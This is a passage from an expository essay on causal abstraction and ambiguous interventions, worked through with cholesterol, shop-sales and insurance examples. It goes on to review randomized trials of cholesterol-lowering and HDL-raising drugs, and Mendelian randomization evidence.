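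The largest error also depends on which interventions are allowed, so a single rarely used diet can determine it. An average error would avoid this problem, but calculating it requires a weight for each realization.

### When a model cannot be wrong

All of these definitions assume that the interventions in the micro-model correspond to known real-world actions. Jørgensen and colleagues' objection to using a model to determine which actions count as interventions therefore applies to these definitions too. A version of the cholesterol example with continuous scores, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, shows how doing so makes the model impossible to refute.

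In this version, LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Heart disease is a score equal to 2 × LDL − HDL plus random noise. An investigator who measures only total cholesterol and heart disease finds that people whose total is one unit higher have heart disease scores half a unit higher on average. He concludes that total cholesterol causes heart disease, and predicts that raising everyone's total by 1 will raise the average heart disease score by 0.5. The table shows three ways to test this prediction.

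| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in heart disease score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The first two results seem to refute the model, but its defender can reply that neither action was really an intervention on total cholesterol. After LDL rises by 1, people with any given total have heart disease scores 1.5 higher than people with that total had before. The defender concludes that the action must have changed heart disease directly as well as through the total. By this standard, only the third action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone.

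The third action meets the defender's standard because it matches the population the investigator studied. In that population, LDL and HDL contribute equally to differences in total cholesterol, so the observed slope of 0.5 reflects an equal mixture. Raising LDL by x and HDL by 1 − x changes the heart disease score by 3x − 1, which equals 0.5 only when x is 0.5. Because the standard allows only this mixture, the prediction cannot fail.

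The defender need not be dishonest, since Jørgensen and colleagues show that the standard follows from four reasonable requirements:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
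- An action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependencies between variables that the causal graph rules out.

They prove that any rule that meets all four requirements is circular. Such a rule counts any action that changes the data as an intervention exactly when the model correctly predicts the action's results.

To make the model testable, researchers have to give up at least one requirement. One alternative that Jørgensen and colleagues consider is to drop the first requirement. An action then counts as an intervention on total cholesterol if it gives the total the intended distribution and heart disease still varies with the total. Raising LDL by 1 meets these conditions. The model predicts a change of 0.5 but the observed change is 2, so the model is refuted, and the investigator doesn't need to know that total cholesterol has components.

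A model with the arrow reversed, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, also fails. It predicts that raising the average heart disease score by 1 will raise average total cholesterol by one sixth, but raising LDL by half a unit raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by one half. A model with no arrow fails too, because the two variables are correlated. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that, under another of their non-circular rules, no causal model of these two variables correctly predicts the effects of intervening on them.

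Under such strict rules, the more actions people can take, the more likely it is that one of them will refute a sensible model. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also consider a rule that counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. This rule makes a model testable, but whether the model passes depends on what "simplest" means. In their example, a person can go to any of three places on the left or three on the right. Two of the places on the left bring a reward and the middle one brings a penalty, so the model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. If the simplest action is the least specific one, the person picks a place on the left at random, and the model is correct. If it is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person always goes to the middle place and never gets the reward, so the model is wrong.

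The same problem affects the set of allowed interventions in an exact transformation. If a modeller allows only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally, total cholesterol passes the test in this example. This restriction is legitimate if no other diets are available, just as it is legitimate to assume that a campaign cannot cast people's votes, but it is circular if the modeller excludes other diets only because they contradict the model.

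In established sciences, shared experimental practice often settles what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues cite making a language model more honest as a case where it does not. Developers could train the model on human ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles, but there is no agreed way to decide whether these are the same intervention.

Researchers who use a finer model still have to decide which real actions count as interventions on its variables. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that justifying a macro-model by its agreement with a micro-model leads to an infinite regress, because the micro-model's interventions also need to be connected to real actions. Replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL resolves the conflict between the diets, but leaves open which diets or drugs count as setting LDL.

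## Predicting effects by weighting the realizations

The usual repair for an ambiguous manipulation is to say how often each realization occurs. Instead of standing for one action, do(X = x) then stands for a probability distribution over all the ways of giving X the value x. The predicted effect is the weighted average of their effects:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ w(r) × P(Y | do(r))

The sum runs over the realizations r of the value x, and the weights w(r) add up to 1. The micro-model gives a single answer for each realization, so do(X = x) also has a single answer once the weights are given.

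In the cholesterol model, the predicted risk at a medium total is 0.1 + 0.7w, where w is the weight of the high-LDL realization. The table gives five defensible choices of w and compares each prediction with the population risk of 0.484.

| Choice of realizations | w | Predicted risk | Change from 0.484 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as among people who already have medium totals | 0.73 | 0.61 | +0.13 |
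| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Adjust LDL only | 0.80 | 0.66 | +0.18 |
| Adjust HDL only | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Leave medium totals alone and split everyone else equally | 0.60 | 0.52 | +0.04 |

Three of these choices put w above the turning point of about 0.55, which makes a medium total look harmful. The other two make it look beneficial, although all five use the same risks for the same realizations. More data on heart disease would not help anyone choose among them, because they differ only in the assumption about what someone will do.

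### Stating the weights openly

One proposal leaves the choice to the modeller but requires her to write it down. A model's predictions usually do not depend on how an intervention is carried out. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) call this unrealistic in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. In their example, someone could "set" a room thermometer's reading by holding a lighter next to it, taping the needle, or swapping it for a digital one that displays no decimals. Their framework has the modeller record the possible ways of carrying out each macro-intervention in an "intervention kernel".

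The kernel affects how much accuracy the macro-model loses. Replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol loses little accuracy if doctors only prescribe a few diets with similar effects on the two, and more if any diet is possible. Suppose every available diet leaves between 75% and 85% of people with the high-LDL realization. The risk then lies between 0.625 and 0.695, so a prediction of 0.66 is off by at most 0.035. If any diet is possible, even the best prediction can be off by 0.35.

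Rischel and Weichwald also consider simplifying a model in several steps, as when a modeller first merges the subtypes of LDL and later merges LDL with HDL. Small errors at each step can combine into a large one. In one of their examples, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, and the modeller removes the influence of one and then the other. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the combined error is 1.52. With both machines on their highest setting, the chance of a temperature above the lowest point on the scale is 39% in the original model and 0.01% in the final one. Under Rischel and Weichwald's own measure, the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps. In the same example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37.

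A kernel does not tell the modeller which weights are right. It does let a critic see them and object.

### Natural proportions

Zhu and colleagues define a macro-intervention as a distribution over realizations that all have exactly the target value. As a default, they suggest the natural macro-intervention, in which the realizations have the same proportions as when nobody intervenes. The first row of the table shows this case, with a predicted risk of 0.61.

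This default is attractive because it makes observation and intervention agree when no common cause lies behind the micro-variables and the outcome. If an investigator gives each person a realization drawn at random from those of people with medium totals, the resulting heart outcomes have the same distribution as those in a survey of people with medium totals. Zhu and colleagues prove this for any pair of variables related in this way. An investigator who knows that nothing confounds the relationship at the finer level can therefore predict the result without knowing what the realizations are or what each one does.

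The same proof implies that other proportions can make observation and experiment disagree even without confounding. Zhu and colleagues show this with the shop whose products cost 2 and 10 euros. Suppose the shop sells an average of 300 of the cheaper product and 100 of the more expensive one each week, the sales of each vary by the same amount from week to week, and the owner wants to raise total sales from 400 to 440.

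| Way of selling 40 more items | Extra at 2 euros | Extra at 10 euros | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pattern of the shop's own busier weeks | 20 | 20 | 240 |
| Adjust only the dearer product, by advertising | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Start selling in a new country with the same buying pattern | 30 | 10 | 160 |

The shop's records show 6 euros of extra revenue for each extra item, and the first method produces the same increase. An owner who uses the second method finds 10 euros per item. Her result differs from the records even though sales and revenue have no hidden common cause, which is the standard explanation when an experiment and an association disagree. Zhu and colleagues call this paradoxical confounding, and conclude that whether a relationship between two macro-variables is confounded depends on how people carry out the intervention.

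The paradox can also occur in reverse, with confounded micro-variables and unconfounded macro-variables. Suppose a promotion adds cut-price sales to the revenue whenever full-price sales rise. If the products' full prices differ enough, the owner may be able to find a mixture of products whose effect on revenue equals the misleading association in the records. The macro-variables are then unconfounded on Zhu and colleagues' definition. That seems a weak sense of the word, because the owner has chosen the intervention to fit the data. Still, the example shows that agreement between a survey and an experiment does not prove that the survey was free of confounding.

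"Natural" is a technical term here. The third method in the table could just as well be called natural, because it raises the sales of every product by the same percentage and keeps the average price at 4 euros. Zhu and colleagues discuss an expansion of this kind and note that it is easy to interpret but will generally make the macro-variables look confounded.

For a gas at equilibrium, there is a reason to prefer one set of weights. Zhu and colleagues point out that the distribution over the states of the molecules is the same whether somebody has measured the pressure or set it. The molecules' motion restores the proportions however the experimenter reached that pressure. The cholesterol model contains no such process. If a diet gives everyone high LDL and low HDL, nothing in the model moves a quarter of them back to high HDL.

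Natural proportions can also be hard to produce on purpose. A retailer with thousands of products would have to draw a sales target for each one from a joint distribution and then meet them all, which Zhu and colleagues admit could be costly. As a simpler substitute, they suggest adding fixed amounts to the micro-variables. In the shop, selling 20 more of each product every week gives the same 6 euros per item.

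### Proportions that differ between groups

A prediction can be wrong even if it weights the realizations in the right overall proportions. Suppose half of a population carries a certain gene. At a medium total, carriers always have high LDL and everyone else always has high HDL. High LDL gives carriers a risk of 0.9 and others a risk of 0.5, while high HDL gives carriers 0.2 and others 0.1. Among people with medium totals, the observed risk is then 0.5. A programme that assigns each person's realization by coin toss also gives half of them high LDL, but the average risk is 0.425, because high LDL is no longer confined to carriers, whom it harms most.

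Epidemiologists such as Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán meet this problem under the name of versions of treatment, meaning the different ways of giving what the records treat as one treatment. The usual estimate for such data divides people into groups c that are alike in whatever affects both the version and the outcome. It finds the rate of the outcome among the treated in each group and averages over the groups:

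Σ P(c) × Σ P(r | x, c) × P(Y | do(r), c)

The outer sum runs over groups and the inner sum over versions. Investigators do not need to record the versions, because the inner sum equals the rate of Y among people in group c who had X = x. But the estimate applies to one particular programme, which treats everyone and gives each group its usual mixture of versions. In the genetic example, carriers get high LDL and everyone else gets high HDL, and the estimate is 0.5. Predicting the result of the coin-tossing programme requires a different calculation, for which investigators would have to know the versions.

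*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* arrives at nearly the same rule from the theory of abstraction. Its insurance example has two cheap plans, with approval rates of 90% and 10%, and the question is what would happen if everyone had a cheap plan. Xia and Bareinboim compare this with Judea Pearl's work on disjunctive interventions, which set a variable to "x₁ or x₂" without specifying which.

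They consider several answers before settling on one:

- Picking one of the plans gives 0.9 or 0.1, but a person who asks about cheap plans in general is unlikely to mean either.
- The extremes are hardly better. The lowest possible answer counts only customers whose claims would succeed under both plans, and the highest counts everyone whose claim would succeed under at least one. If success under one plan is independent of success under the other, these are 0.09 and 0.91.
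- Each customer could keep the cheap plan she already has. This works for people with cheap plans but gives no guidance for the half of customers with expensive ones. It also brings in the unrecorded reasons why people have the plans they do, which can confound the estimate.
- Using the overall proportions of the two plans ignores the difference between the companies.

Xia and Bareinboim therefore weight each realization by its probability given both the macro-value and the causes of the macro-variable, here the company. At the first company, 40% of customers have the good cheap plan and 10% have the bad one, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the predicted approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second company, the weights are reversed and the rate is 0.26. If 70% of customers are with the first company, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596. The paper reports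 the same figure, although its first description of the example divides customers evenly between the companies, which would give 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues give a test for whether this extra care is necessary. When variable A causes B and B causes C, weights that take account of A predict the same effects as weights that ignore it only if A gives no further information about C once B is known. The insurance example fails this test because, among customers with cheap plans, knowing the company still helps to predict approval.

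The rule becomes harder to apply when the relevant cause is hidden. Xia and Bareinboim imagine records that give each customer's hospital but not her insurer, where customers choose a hospital that their insurer covers. The hospital does not cause anyone to have a particular plan, so weights that depend only on recorded causes would not vary by hospital, and the predicted approval rate would be the same at both hospitals. The actual rates differ because a customer's hospital is evidence of her insurer. Their final rule therefore lets the weights also depend on hidden causes, but only insofar as those causes also affect other variables in the model.

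### Projected abstractions

A macro-model with such weights has to represent what the coarse description leaves out. Xia and Bareinboim divide the plan into an observed part, whether it is cheap or expensive, and an unobserved part, which specifies the particular cheap or expensive plan. They add the unobserved part, with a distribution given by the weighting rule, to the model's background noise. In the resulting model, called a projected abstraction, every question about the macro-variables has a definite answer, including questions about what would have happened to a customer under a different plan. They prove that these answers match the micro-model's. The match depends on translating every macro-intervention into the micro-model with the same weights, and the proof does not show that anyone will use those weights.

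Weighting the realizations requires extra arrows on the causal graph. In the insurance example, the macro-model needs an arrow straight from the company to approval, because the unobserved part of the plan depends on the company. Something similar happens when a coarse cause has two effects. Heart disease and Disease 1 both depend on HDL, so total cholesterol alone does not account for the association between them, and the macro-model has to represent the missing detail as a hidden common cause. The more of these connections a model has, the fewer effects an investigator can work out from population data. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge this and suggest that a finer description may sometimes be better.

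They test the need for the extra arrows on images of handwritten digits. Odd digits are red 90% of the time and otherwise blue, and even digits are the reverse. Blue digits are light 70% of the time and red ones 30%. A label records whether the image is red and is wrong 10% of the time. The macro-model reduces each image from 3,072 numbers to whether it is light or dark. They ask how often the label would be "red" if someone made the image light, given that the digit is 0.

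Among light images of a 0, about 4.5% are red, so the label is "red" about 14% of the time. Among light images of all digits, 30% are red, and the label is "red" 34% of the time. A graph without an arrow from digit to label implies the same probability of a "red" label for every digit, so it cannot give 14% for a 0 and a much higher figure for a 1.

Xia and Bareinboim trained three neural networks over ten trials. The network without the extra arrow never learned the correct answer, however much data it had. The network with the arrow and the one trained on the full images both improved with more data, but the full-image network had larger errors. In this experiment, the coarse description was an advantage when the graph included the extra arrow.

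The other experiment generates images of digits, each of which has its own colour 90% of the time. For example, zeros are usually red and fives are usually cyan. A model that captures the causes should produce mostly red zeros when asked for typical zeros, zeros of every colour when someone sets the digit to 0, and mostly cyan zeros when asked what images of fives would have looked like as zeros. An earlier method did this reasonably well when it summarized each image in 16 numbers, but failed when it had only one bit. The new method, which fills in the missing detail by sampling from the natural distribution, worked even with one bit. In a further comparison using summaries of 1 to 256 bits, the older method's images gradually improved as the summary grew, while the new method's were equally good throughout.

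The evidence for the generated images is a set of samples to look at, with no numerical score. Good samples also show only limited success, because a method that fills in missing detail at random produces a plausible image, but not necessarily the one it started from. Similarly, a forecast can get the number of heart disease cases right without identifying the patients. In both experiments, the natural proportions define the correct answer, so neither experiment tests a prediction against an intervention that uses other proportions.

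### When the direction of causation depends on the realization

Besides changing the size and sign of an effect, the weights can change which macro-variable is the cause. Suppose a company has two shops. In the northern shop, every extra 100 euros of advertising brings in 300 euros of sales. In the southern shop, advertising has no effect on sales, but the manager spends a tenth of his sales revenue on advertising. Head office sees only total advertising and total sales.

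If head office raises total advertising by 100 euros in the north, total sales rise by 300 euros. The same increase in the south doesn't change sales. If head office instead raises total sales by 300 euros by sending a large customer to one of the shops, advertising rises by 30 euros if the shop is in the south and stays the same if it is in the north. So total advertising causes total sales for someone who can change advertising and sales only in the north, while total sales cause total advertising for someone who can change them only in the south. If a weighting includes both shops, the causal graph needs arrows in both directions.

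Xia and Bareinboim's method excludes this system because it requires the groups of micro-variables to have a causal order. Zhu and colleagues likewise assume that the micro-variables behind the cause come before those behind the effect. These restrictions are reasonable for LDL, HDL and heart disease, but harder to justify for national output and employment, which each combine the activity of many firms and workers that affect one another.

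*Phenomenological Causality* proposes instead that the modeller first list the actions she regards as elementary, and then draw the arrows so that each of these actions changes the mechanism of only one variable. If the elementary actions are those available in the northern shop, the arrow runs from total advertising to total sales. If they are those available in the southern shop, it runs the other way. This gives a clear answer, but it makes the causal graph depend on the list. The modeller must also judge which actions are elementary, which is difficult in just those cases where the causal direction was in doubt.

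### When someone chooses other proportions

A weighted prediction is correct when the intervention produces the assumed mixture among the right people, or when the realizations have nearly the same effect. Otherwise, the error in the cholesterol model is 0.7 times the difference between the assumed and actual weights of the high-LDL realization. If an official relies on the natural figure of 0.61 and then introduces a diet that gives everyone high HDL, the risk will be 0.1. There will be 384 fewer cases of heart disease per 1,000 people, instead of the roughly 125 extra cases she predicted.

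People who intervene seldom have a reason to reproduce natural proportions. They use the cheapest method, the most familiar one, or the only one they can carry out. If the shop's manager has to sell 40 more items and the cheaper product is easier to sell, he may sell 40 more of that product. Revenue then rises by 80 euros instead of the 240 predicted from the records. The prediction fails because the manager chose the realization for a reason that had no influence on the pattern in the records.

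*Phenomenological Causality* uses the hours of a day as an example. Work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24 hours, so nobody can exercise for an extra hour without giving up an hour of something else. Suppose that people who exercise a lot mostly take the time from other leisure. Their health would then be a poor guide to what happens to a patient who is advised to exercise more and does so by sleeping less.

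A successful programme can also change the natural proportions. If half the population in the cholesterol model adopts the high-HDL diet, medium totals become much more common, and most people with a medium total now have high HDL. The share of this group with high LDL falls from 73% to 22%, so the observed risk at a medium total falls from 0.61 to about 0.26. An investigator who repeated the survey would conclude that medium cholesterol had become much safer, although each realization carries the same risk as before.

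Comparing two values of a macro-variable is harder because each value has its own weights. In *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, schooling can appear to do harm for this reason. Suppose a useful year of school adds 3,000 euros to a person's annual income and a nearly useless one adds 100. If people with twelve years of schooling had eight useful years and four nearly useless ones, school added 24,400 euros to their annual incomes. If people with thirteen years had six useful years and seven nearly useless ones, it added 18,700. With natural weights, the thirteenth year appears to reduce annual income by 5,700 euros. This correctly predicts the effect of a policy that replaces the first mix of years with the second. But it has the wrong sign for a pupil deciding whether to stay another year, since even a nearly useless year would add 100 euros.

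Investigators who are unsure of the weights can report how large an error would change the conclusion. In the cholesterol model, the high-LDL realization has a weight of 0.73 under natural proportions, and the model predicts harm. That prediction holds until the weight falls to 0.55. If the weight could plausibly be lower than that for the available diets, the survey does not settle whether to recommend them.

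This calculation requires the risk of each realization, but a weaker calculation is possible when the realizations are hidden. If the programme uses no realization more than k times as often as it occurs naturally at a medium total, and each realization has the same effect as before, then the risk cannot exceed k × 0.61 and the proportion who stay healthy cannot exceed k × 0.39. With k = 1.25, the risk must lie between about 0.51 and 0.76, so the programme does harm whatever the realizations are. Once k passes about 1.32, the lower limit drops below 0.484 and the programme might do good. A diet that gives everyone high HDL uses that realization 3.7 times as often as it occurs naturally, and at that value of k the limits allow any risk from 0 to 1.

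## Trials of treatments that change blood cholesterol

The risks in Spirtes and Scheines's model are invented, but investigators have changed people's cholesterol in randomized trials since the 1960s, using diets and several kinds of drug, and the results also differ. The usual explanation, that some treatments act on LDL and others on HDL, accounts for surprisingly little of the difference.

### Corn oil and simvastatin

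Between 1968 and 1973, the Minnesota Coronary Experiment randomly assigned 9,570 patients in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home to one of two diets. The meals looked alike, and neither patients nor staff knew who was eating which. The control diet kept the usual amount of saturated fat. In the other diet, corn oil and corn-oil margarine halved the saturated fat and nearly quadrupled the linoleic acid, the main fatty acid in corn oil.

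The investigators expected lower cholesterol to mean fewer heart attacks and deaths. In 1989, they published only part of their results. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, recovered much of the rest from magnetic tapes and paper files. Among the 2,355 patients who stayed on their diets for at least a year, total cholesterol fell by 13.8% with corn oil and by 1.0% with the control diet. But the corn oil group did not live longer. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* gives the rates of heart attacks and sudden deaths published in 1989 as 27.2 per 1,000 person-years with corn oil and 25.7 without.

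Lowering total cholesterol prolonged life in the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S). Simvastatin is a statin, a drug that slows the body's production of cholesterol. According to *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* (1994), doctors gave simvastatin or a placebo to people who had angina or had survived a heart attack, and followed them for a median of 5.4 years. Simvastatin lowered total cholesterol by 25%. In the simvastatin group 182 people died, compared with 256 in the placebo group. Coronary deaths (111 against 189) account for the whole difference.

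Corn oil probably lowered total cholesterol by lowering LDL rather than HDL, as simvastatin did, so the cholesterol example probably doesn't apply here. The Minnesota investigators never measured LDL and HDL separately, but Ramsden and colleagues cite many other trials in which the same change of fats lowered LDL and left HDL unchanged. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35% and raised HDL by 8%.

Part of the explanation may be that the Minnesota trial was a weaker test. Its patients stayed for about 460 days on average, only a quarter of them for a year or more, and their cholesterol fell by about half as much as in 4S. *Research Review*, from Harvard's Nutrition Source, also says the experiment had serious limitations. Ramsden and colleagues pooled it with four similar trials, for a total of 10,808 people. Coronary deaths were 13% higher with the diets, but the margin of error ran from 17% lower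 to 54% higher. This result is not evidence that the diets help, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

Ramsden and colleagues favour another explanation, that the oil itself does harm. The body oxidizes some of its linoleic acid, and the products may damage arteries whatever happens to cholesterol. That would make corn oil a side-path intervention. But they also suggest that the oil makes LDL particles easier to oxidize, and so more harmful. The harm would then run through LDL, and the same LDL level would be more dangerous when someone reaches it with corn oil, which would make LDL a heterogeneous variable. The trial cannot distinguish these accounts, because both predict that cholesterol falls and deaths do not.

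The choice of diet matters more on either account than the investigators assumed. They predicted cholesterol with the Keys equation:

change in cholesterol (mg/dL) = 1.3 × (2 × change in saturated fat − change in polyunsaturated fat)

Cutting saturated fat's share of calories by 5 percentage points lowers blood cholesterol by 13 mg/dL, and so does raising polyunsaturated fat's share by 10 points. A doctor who cares only about cholesterol has no reason to prefer one diet to the other, but only the second adds a large amount of linoleic acid.

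In the Minnesota data, each fall of 30 mg/dL in a patient's cholesterol was also associated with a 22% higher risk of death. This compares patients whose cholesterol fell by different amounts, and nobody randomized those amounts. The association was just as strong in the control group, whose diet barely changed cholesterol, and it was absent in patients under 65. One would expect both results if frailty and illness lower cholesterol in old people who are close to death. The association remained after Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for changes in weight and blood pressure, two signs of frailty, but they still call it observational. It provides little evidence about the effect of lowering cholesterol on purpose.

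### The effect of a drug and the effect of a level

4S tested simvastatin, but its doctors adjusted the dose to bring each patient's total cholesterol between 3.0 and 5.2 mmol/L (about 116 to 200 mg/dL). A computer at the central laboratory generated the instructions to change doses. The doctors doubled the dose for 37% of the simvastatin patients, and after a year 72% had reached the target. Total cholesterol was a good guide to treatment because the doctors could change only the amount of simvastatin. We can't infer from the result what would have happened if they had pursued the same target with corn oil.

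Berzuini and Bernardinelli (2026), in *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research*, distinguish the question of what happens when patients are given a particular treatment from the question of what happens when the treatment's target, such as LDL, is changed by whatever means. A randomized trial can answer the first question, but a trial of one drug does not answer the second, because the difference between its two groups combines the effect of the target with every other effect of the drug. Measuring LDL during the trial doesn't remove the problem, because working out how much of the benefit passed through LDL requires assumptions that randomization does not supply.

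The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a warning example. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats seemed a sensible aim. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, even though the investigators had restricted the trial to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

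That result has at least three possible explanations. If the extra beats are dangerous and the drugs do harm in some unrelated way, a drug that suppresses the beats without that harm could save lives. If the harm comes from the way these drugs suppress the beats, other drugs that work in the same way may also be harmful. And if damage to the heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats by any method would not prevent the deaths.

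### Drugs that raise HDL

The same three possibilities arise for HDL, which several companies tried to raise in the 2000s. Most of their drugs block a protein called CETP, which moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking it leaves more cholesterol in HDL and less in LDL. If HDL is protective and LDL is harmful, both changes should help.

The first large test was ILLUMINATE, a double-blind trial in 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took the CETP inhibitor torcetrapib. After a year, patients on torcetrapib had 72% higher HDL and 25% lower LDL than at the start. But they had 25% more major cardiovascular events and 58% more deaths than patients on atorvastatin alone. The trial was planned to last an average of 4.5 years but ended after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

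Four later trials used other drugs. In dal-OUTCOMES, patients recently hospitalized with a heart attack or unstable angina took dalcetrapib, a weaker CETP inhibitor that hardly changes LDL. AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin, a B vitamin that raises HDL and lowers LDL in large doses, in patients already taking LDL-lowering drugs. REVEAL tested the CETP inhibitor anacetrapib in patients taking a statin. The last column of the table gives the rate of each trial's main outcome relative to the control group, with the 95% confidence interval.

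| Trial | Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Relative rate of main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE | Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| dal-OUTCOMES | Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | About +30% | Little change | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| AIM-HIGH | Niacin | 3,414 | From 35 to 42 mg/dL | From 74 to 62 mg/dL | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) |
| HPS2-THRIVE | Niacin with laropiprant | 25,673 | +6 mg/dL | −10 mg/dL | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) |
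| REVEAL | Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

All four drugs raised HDL, but only anacetrapib clearly helped. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, but its benefit can be explained by the fall of about 17 mg/dL in non-HDL cholesterol that it also caused. In the statin trials taken together, lowering LDL by 39 mg/dL prevented roughly a fifth of major vascular events. At that rate, a fall of 17 mg/dL should prevent about 9% of events, which is what REVEAL found. The same calculation for HPS2-THRIVE predicts 6% fewer events, and the trial found 4% fewer, with a margin of error that includes 6%. Neither trial shows an additional benefit that could be credited to HDL, although the margins of error leave room for a small one.

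Dalcetrapib comes closest to intervening on HDL alone, and it had no detectable benefit for the heart. Niacin did better in one older trial. *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients* mentions the Coronary Drug Project, in which patients assigned to niacin had 11% lower mortality over 15 years. Those patients were not taking statins, so they had much more LDL for niacin to lower.

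### Why torcetrapib did harm

Torcetrapib's LDL reduction should have prevented about a tenth of cardiovascular events. Patients who took the drug had a quarter more events than the control group, so some other effect of the drug must have outweighed the benefit.

The most obvious possible cause of the harm is blood pressure. Torcetrapib raised systolic pressure by 5.4 mm Hg on average. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and patients' potassium fell while their sodium and bicarbonate rose, as expected with extra aldosterone. None of these changes is a way of having a high HDL level. If a second drug held HDL and LDL at their old values, torcetrapib would presumably still raise blood pressure. By that test, torcetrapib is a side-path intervention.

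This doesn't show that the side path caused the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) describes an analysis in which the patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than the others. This is evidence against blood pressure as the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive, because nobody randomized the size of the rise. A failing heart, for example, may both limit the rise in blood pressure and make death more likely. In another analysis, deaths on torcetrapib were more common among patients whose potassium fell, or whose bicarbonate rose, by more than the median amount. This does suggest that the side path contributed to the deaths, through aldosterone. But the investigators made this comparison after seeing the results, and nobody randomized the changes in potassium or bicarbonate either.

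The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful. That would be closer to heterogeneity, since raising HDL this way would be worse than raising it some other way. In an editorial published with the trial, Daniel Rader noted that torcetrapib had no effect on the progression of artery disease in earlier imaging studies. If the drug had protected the arteries through HDL and done harm only by an unrelated route, those studies might have shown some of the protection, though higher blood pressure could have masked it.

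Later drugs give better evidence about the cause of torcetrapib's harm than any analysis within ILLUMINATE. Anacetrapib also blocks CETP and raised HDL more than torcetrapib did, yet its patients had fewer events. So neither blocking CETP nor the resulting HDL level can explain the harm from torcetrapib, unless anacetrapib had a hidden benefit that offset the same harm. Dalcetrapib was harder to interpret at first. The American College of Cardiology's *A Study of Dalcetrapib in Patients Hospitalized for an Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2013) notes that it also increased blood pressure and a marker of inflammation, and raises the question of whether all CETP inhibitors do this. But blood pressure rose by 0.6 mm Hg, a ninth of the increase with torcetrapib.

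The best explanation of the harm is therefore an effect specific to torcetrapib and separate from its effect on HDL. It is still unknown whether this effect caused harm through blood pressure, some other action of aldosterone or something nobody measured. Dalcetrapib, which lacked this effect, still did not produce the benefit expected from raising HDL.

### Evidence from genes

Genetic studies can separate the effects of blocking a drug's target from the drug's other effects. Some people inherit a variant that makes CETP less active, much as a CETP inhibitor would. These carriers should show a mild form of any side effect that comes from blocking CETP, but not of side effects that come from other properties of the drug, since they have never taken it. Reecha Sofat and colleagues made this comparison in 2010. The variants changed HDL and LDL in the same direction as torcetrapib but had no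 association with blood pressure, which suggests that torcetrapib raised blood pressure by some means other than blocking CETP.

The general method is Mendelian randomization. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so people with a variant that raises LDL should resemble people without it in most other respects. Investigators compare how often the two groups fall ill. Berzuini and Bernardinelli list three assumptions: the variant changes the target, shares no cause with the disease, and affects the disease only through the target. The third can fail because a variant, like a drug, can also affect the disease in other ways. A lifelong difference in LDL may also have a larger effect than a few years of treatment.

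Comparing several genes helps test whether they affect the heart by routes other than LDL. Statins act on the enzyme HMGCR, and a newer class of drugs acts on the protein PCSK9. In a study of 112,772 people cited by Berzuini and Bernardinelli, variants in either gene that lowered LDL by 10 mg/dL reduced the odds of a heart attack or coronary death by the same 19%. This agreement would be a coincidence if each gene also affected the heart by its own separate route. The FOURIER drug trial is consistent with the genetic results. It gave 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease, nearly all of whom were also taking a statin, either a PCSK9 inhibitor or a placebo, and 9.8% of the drug group had a cardiovascular event, compared with 11.3% of the placebo group.

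Different genes can give matching results because they act through the same mechanism. Variants in HMGCR and PCSK9 both lower LDL by making more LDL receptors available, which lets the liver take more LDL out of the blood. Perhaps the extra receptors protect the heart in some other way, and the fall in LDL is a by-product. Berzuini and Bernardinelli point out that the results for the two genes would also match in that case. To tell whether the protection comes from lower LDL or from the receptors, investigators would have to lower LDL without changing the receptors.

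Genetic studies have mostly not shown that raising HDL prevents heart attacks. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant in the gene LIPG that raises HDL by about 5.5 mg/dL and hardly affects other blood fats. In population surveys, people with HDL that much higher have about 13% fewer heart attacks. Carriers of the variant had practically the same risk as everyone else (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). A score built from 14 variants that raise HDL also showed no clear protection, although its confidence interval was much wider.

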